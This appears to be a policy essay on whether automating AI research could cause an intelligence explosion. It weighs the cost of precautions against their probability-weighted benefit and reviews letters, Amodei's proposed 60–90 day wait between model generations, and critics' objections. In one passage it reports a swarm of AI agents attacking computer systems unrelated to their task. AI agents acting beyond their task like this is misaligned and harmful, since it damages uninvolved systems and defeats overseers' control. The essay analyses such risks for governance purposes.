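They then ask readers to imagine all the developments from 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The hypothetical makes it easy to see why institutions might fail to keep up, and it requires no evidence that history will ever move so fast.

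A few paragraphs later, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that this is "not just a thought experiment" and that advanced AI is "in fact likely" to drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. In their outline, they make this prediction conditional on AI being able to substitute for human researchers.

Their main argument supports the conditional prediction. They estimate that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available for running it grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the two were equal and kept growing at these rates, total research effort would rise about 13-fold in the following year. This would probably speed up technological progress a great deal, although experiments and factories could still hold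 it back. The calculation doesn't show when AI will match human researchers, a question they address separately.

Nordmann's charge doesn't quite fit the proposals, since they do give reasons for thinking that the condition will be met. But a reader who remembers the 31-hour missile crisis may feel more confident about what will happen in the next decade than those reasons warrant.

The Centre for the Governance of AI published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Eric Horvitz is also an author, although he had co-chaired the panel that complained about people dwelling on radical long-term outcomes of AI.

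The paper's title introduces a hypothetical, and the text mostly stays conditional. It says that automating AI research "could" cause an explosion and that the evidence for this is preliminary. It attributes the forecast of full automation within a few years to "some experts". It also includes facts about the present, such as Anthropic's report in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

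Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks such figures have led to speculation they don't support. He distinguishes delegating a task to AI from automating it, and automating tasks from automating the whole process of research. Even an automated process might not produce faster progress. He points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects the same pattern in AI research, with people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

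The brief also predicts that automation will add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. According to Smith, Ramez Naam has argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If he is right, a million AI researchers might achieve much less than people would expect from their number.

These objections make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. Whether that possibility justifies preparing depends on what people would have to give up to prepare.

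### When is preparing worth the cost?

Let p be the probability of an intelligence explosion, C the cost of some measure, and L the loss that the measure would prevent if the explosion came. Whoever takes the measure pays C for certain and avoids L with probability p. On average, the measure is worth taking if

p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L,

p > C ÷ L

Suppose L is 40, in any unit. A measure that costs 1 is worth taking if the probability exceeds 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. A measure that costs 20 is worth taking only if the probability exceeds 50%. The table shows the average gain or loss from each measure at three probabilities.

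| Probability of an explosion | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.96 | −19.96 |
| 20% | +7 | −12 |
| 60% | +23 | +4 |

Ege Erdil, who put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%, should therefore accept the less demanding measure and reject the more demanding one. At 60%, which is within the range Daniel Kokotajlo gave, both are worthwhile. The two men therefore have no reason to disagree about the less demanding measure, even though their forecasts differ. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject both.

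L covers only the loss that the measure would prevent, so a precaution that wouldn't work isn't justified, however bad the outcome. If the cheap measure had a one in four chance of working, L would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to 10%. A measure that has other benefits has a lower threshold. For example, if outside audits cost 1 but save 0.6 by catching ordinary security problems, their net cost is 0.4 and the threshold falls to 1%.

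The recommendations in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* vary widely in cost. Requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated costs little, as does writing emergency plans for major cyberattacks, which would be useful even if AI progress slowed down. A speed limit on AI capabilities could delay medical discoveries and cost companies a great deal of money, so justifying it requires a much higher probability of an intelligence explosion.

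The views of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* fit this pattern. They were split over regulatory "red lines", but nearly all favoured transparency. Transparency imposes little burden, so people with very different forecasts can support it.

### Problems with the threshold

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on the record of similar events, on a well-tested theory, or on their own judgement. For an unprecedented catastrophe they have only judgement, and nobody can check how accurate it is for events that happen at most once.

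This is a strong objection to any policy whose threshold lies in the middle of the range of serious estimates. If those estimates run from 1% to 50%, arguing about whether the right number is 18% or 22% is a waste of time. But every estimate in that range would justify a measure with a threshold of 0.5%, and none would justify one with a threshold of 70%. A government that declines to give a number is still making a decision, because if it does nothing, it is acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

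Preparing for one possibility can also make another more likely. Suppose a slowdown would prevent a loss of 40 in an intelligence explosion that has a 10% chance of happening, an average benefit of 4. If the slowdown also created a 10% chance that a hostile government would take the lead in AI, and this would be equally bad, the benefit would disappear even before counting the slowdown's direct harms. People who consider only one hypothetical can justify almost any policy. Both sides do this, and the hostile government is often as speculative as the explosion.

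The formula can also give absurd results when losses are vast. A one in a billion chance of losing a trillion lives is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so the formula would justify large sacrifices to prevent it, even though nobody could tell whether the chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard calls it absurd to let the possibility of human extinction, however unlikely, outweigh every other consideration. His reason is that every innovation carries some tiny risk of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

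Howard's objection is sound against people who say that any chance at all is enough to justify a policy, but much weaker against someone who can defend a probability of 10%. That person should not add that even a one in a billion chance would justify the same policy, because this makes their evidence for the 10% irrelevant.

### If-then commitments and the evidence dilemma

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by Bengio first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too quickly for them to protect people in time.

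More evidence may not bring agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see today's use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to using a spreadsheet instead of paper.

If-then commitments, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if it observes a certain thing, are one way to deal with the dilemma. Holden Karnofsky has promoted them, and Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress is an example. These commitments use the same words as the statements Nordmann criticised but avoid his objection, because nobody has to act until the "if" comes true.

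Suppose that the probability of an explosion is 20% and that a measure costing 20 would prevent a loss of 40. Taking the measure now loses 12 on average. Now suppose that a warning sign appears in 90% of cases where an explosion is coming and 10% of cases where it isn't. The probability of seeing the sign is 26%, made up of an 18% chance of a true alarm and an 8% chance of a false one. A government that acts only after seeing the sign pays 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 on average and prevents losses of 0.18 × 40 = 7.2. It therefore gains 2 on average, even though acting immediately would have been a mistake.

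But the sign has to appear early enough for the measure to help. If half of the true alarms came too late, the measure would prevent losses of only 3.6, and the commitment would lose 1.6 on average. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If AI research were running at ten times its old pace, more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen during such a study.

People also have to agree that they have seen the sign, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows, and be willing to act on it. A company that promised to slow down may find reasons to reinterpret its promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Writing the rule in advance makes such reinterpretation more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

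### The July letter

In July 2026, hundreds of people who build AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the first signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

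The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They were describing a hypothetical and claiming that its probability is not negligible. They gave no date and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted society to have the option, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

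Research into how countries could verify one another's compliance costs little compared with a slowdown, so a probability of a few per cent could justify it. Opponents could still argue that governments would use the tools too readily once they had them. That would be a reason to include part of the cost of a slowdown when deciding whether the research is worthwhile.

Some signatories went much further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", but John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, mentioned only the "possible need" for coordination. The 1,171 signatures therefore show broad support for developing the tools among people who know the technology well, but they don't show that every signatory expects an explosion.

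### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and asked for more in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This is a claim about the present, and METR's later study of Anthropic partly supports it.

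Amodei's other main concern was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning has a date, but the word "could" makes it hard to score. If no swarm has done this by September 2027, he might reasonably say that one could have, or that companies had been more careful because of warnings like his.

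The incident is evidence of the kind of present problem Nordmann wanted people to notice. Companies would have to prevent such attacks even if recursive self-improvement turned out to be slow.

Amodei also explained why he thought a 2023 proposal to pause AI had made little sense. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so researchers could not have used the extra time well. He thinks they could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. In terms of the threshold, he is claiming that a slowdown would now prevent a greater loss, which is different from claiming that an explosion has become more likely.

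*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace AI development. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

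The first three elements would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, so even a low probability of one is enough to justify them. The speed limit relies on the conditional prediction that AI would advance too fast for humans to control if it improved itself without limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

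Such a wait would slow an explosion considerably without stopping progress, because it would set a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time, the length of each round of the feedback loop. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If each round made AI systems 50% better at research, six rounds would make them about 11 times better and four would make them about 5 times better, compared with about 130 times for a year of monthly rounds.

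Its trigger is also simpler than Anthropic's threshold, because inspectors would only have to know when a company began using a new model, not how fast progress was. Companies might still argue about what counts as a new model, particularly if they improved their systems through frequent small updates.

Amodei said that Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay. A costly delay is better evidence than an essay that a company believes its own warnings, but it does little to show whether the warnings are correct.

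Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised Amodei from the other side, for asserting without much argument that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". The complaint is fair, because people who expect careful companies to control superintelligence are also making a prediction, and they need evidence for it just as people who predict disaster do.

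### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks's claim is about who would benefit from the plan, and its truth doesn't depend on whether or when an intelligence explosion happens.

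There is reason to suspect that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic, which is one of the companies best able to pay for audits and to influence how regulators define safety. But some of the proposals would be odd choices for a company trying to protect itself. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. The best test would be to examine the rules themselves and ask which companies would bear the cost.

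Sacks also suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that people were exaggerating the danger, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." His implicit forecast that the danger is small needs support as much as Amodei's forecast does, and the charge of regulatory capture can't provide it.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to requiring government approval. He also thought companies worried about speed should slow down without asking for anything in return.

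Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would prevent a $40 million loss, but the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 million. Because the company can lose only $10 million, it takes the measure only if it thinks the probability of the loss is above 10%, while for society as a whole the threshold is 2.5%. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters larger than they could pay for, and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might also leave no one able to sue.

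Slowing down alone has a similar weakness. The company bears the full burden but prevents only a small part of the loss if its rivals continue. Sacks is right that nobody is stopping Anthropic from slowing down, but a company could sincerely want a rule that applied to everyone and still decline to slow down alone.

### Is the explosion the wrong question?

Smith wrote in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether people should slow AI down to stop it from causing an explosion. He was increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have. His claim is about relevance, so evidence about how likely an explosion is would not refute it. The claim would be wrong if people should act differently depending on that likelihood.

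How much the debate about an intelligence explosion matters depends on the policy. A defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks may be worthwhile even if AI never improves beyond its present level, so the debate is a distraction when deciding whether to build one. But the main purpose of a mandatory wait before each new generation of AI is to slow the feedback loop, so someone who is certain that the loop will soon run out of improvements has little reason to accept the delay.

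People can support some limit of this kind without expecting an explosion soon. Narayanan doubts that current evidence shows one is near, but he thinks keeping control depends on AI research still needing people. He considers full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would complete the whole research loop without people, a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.
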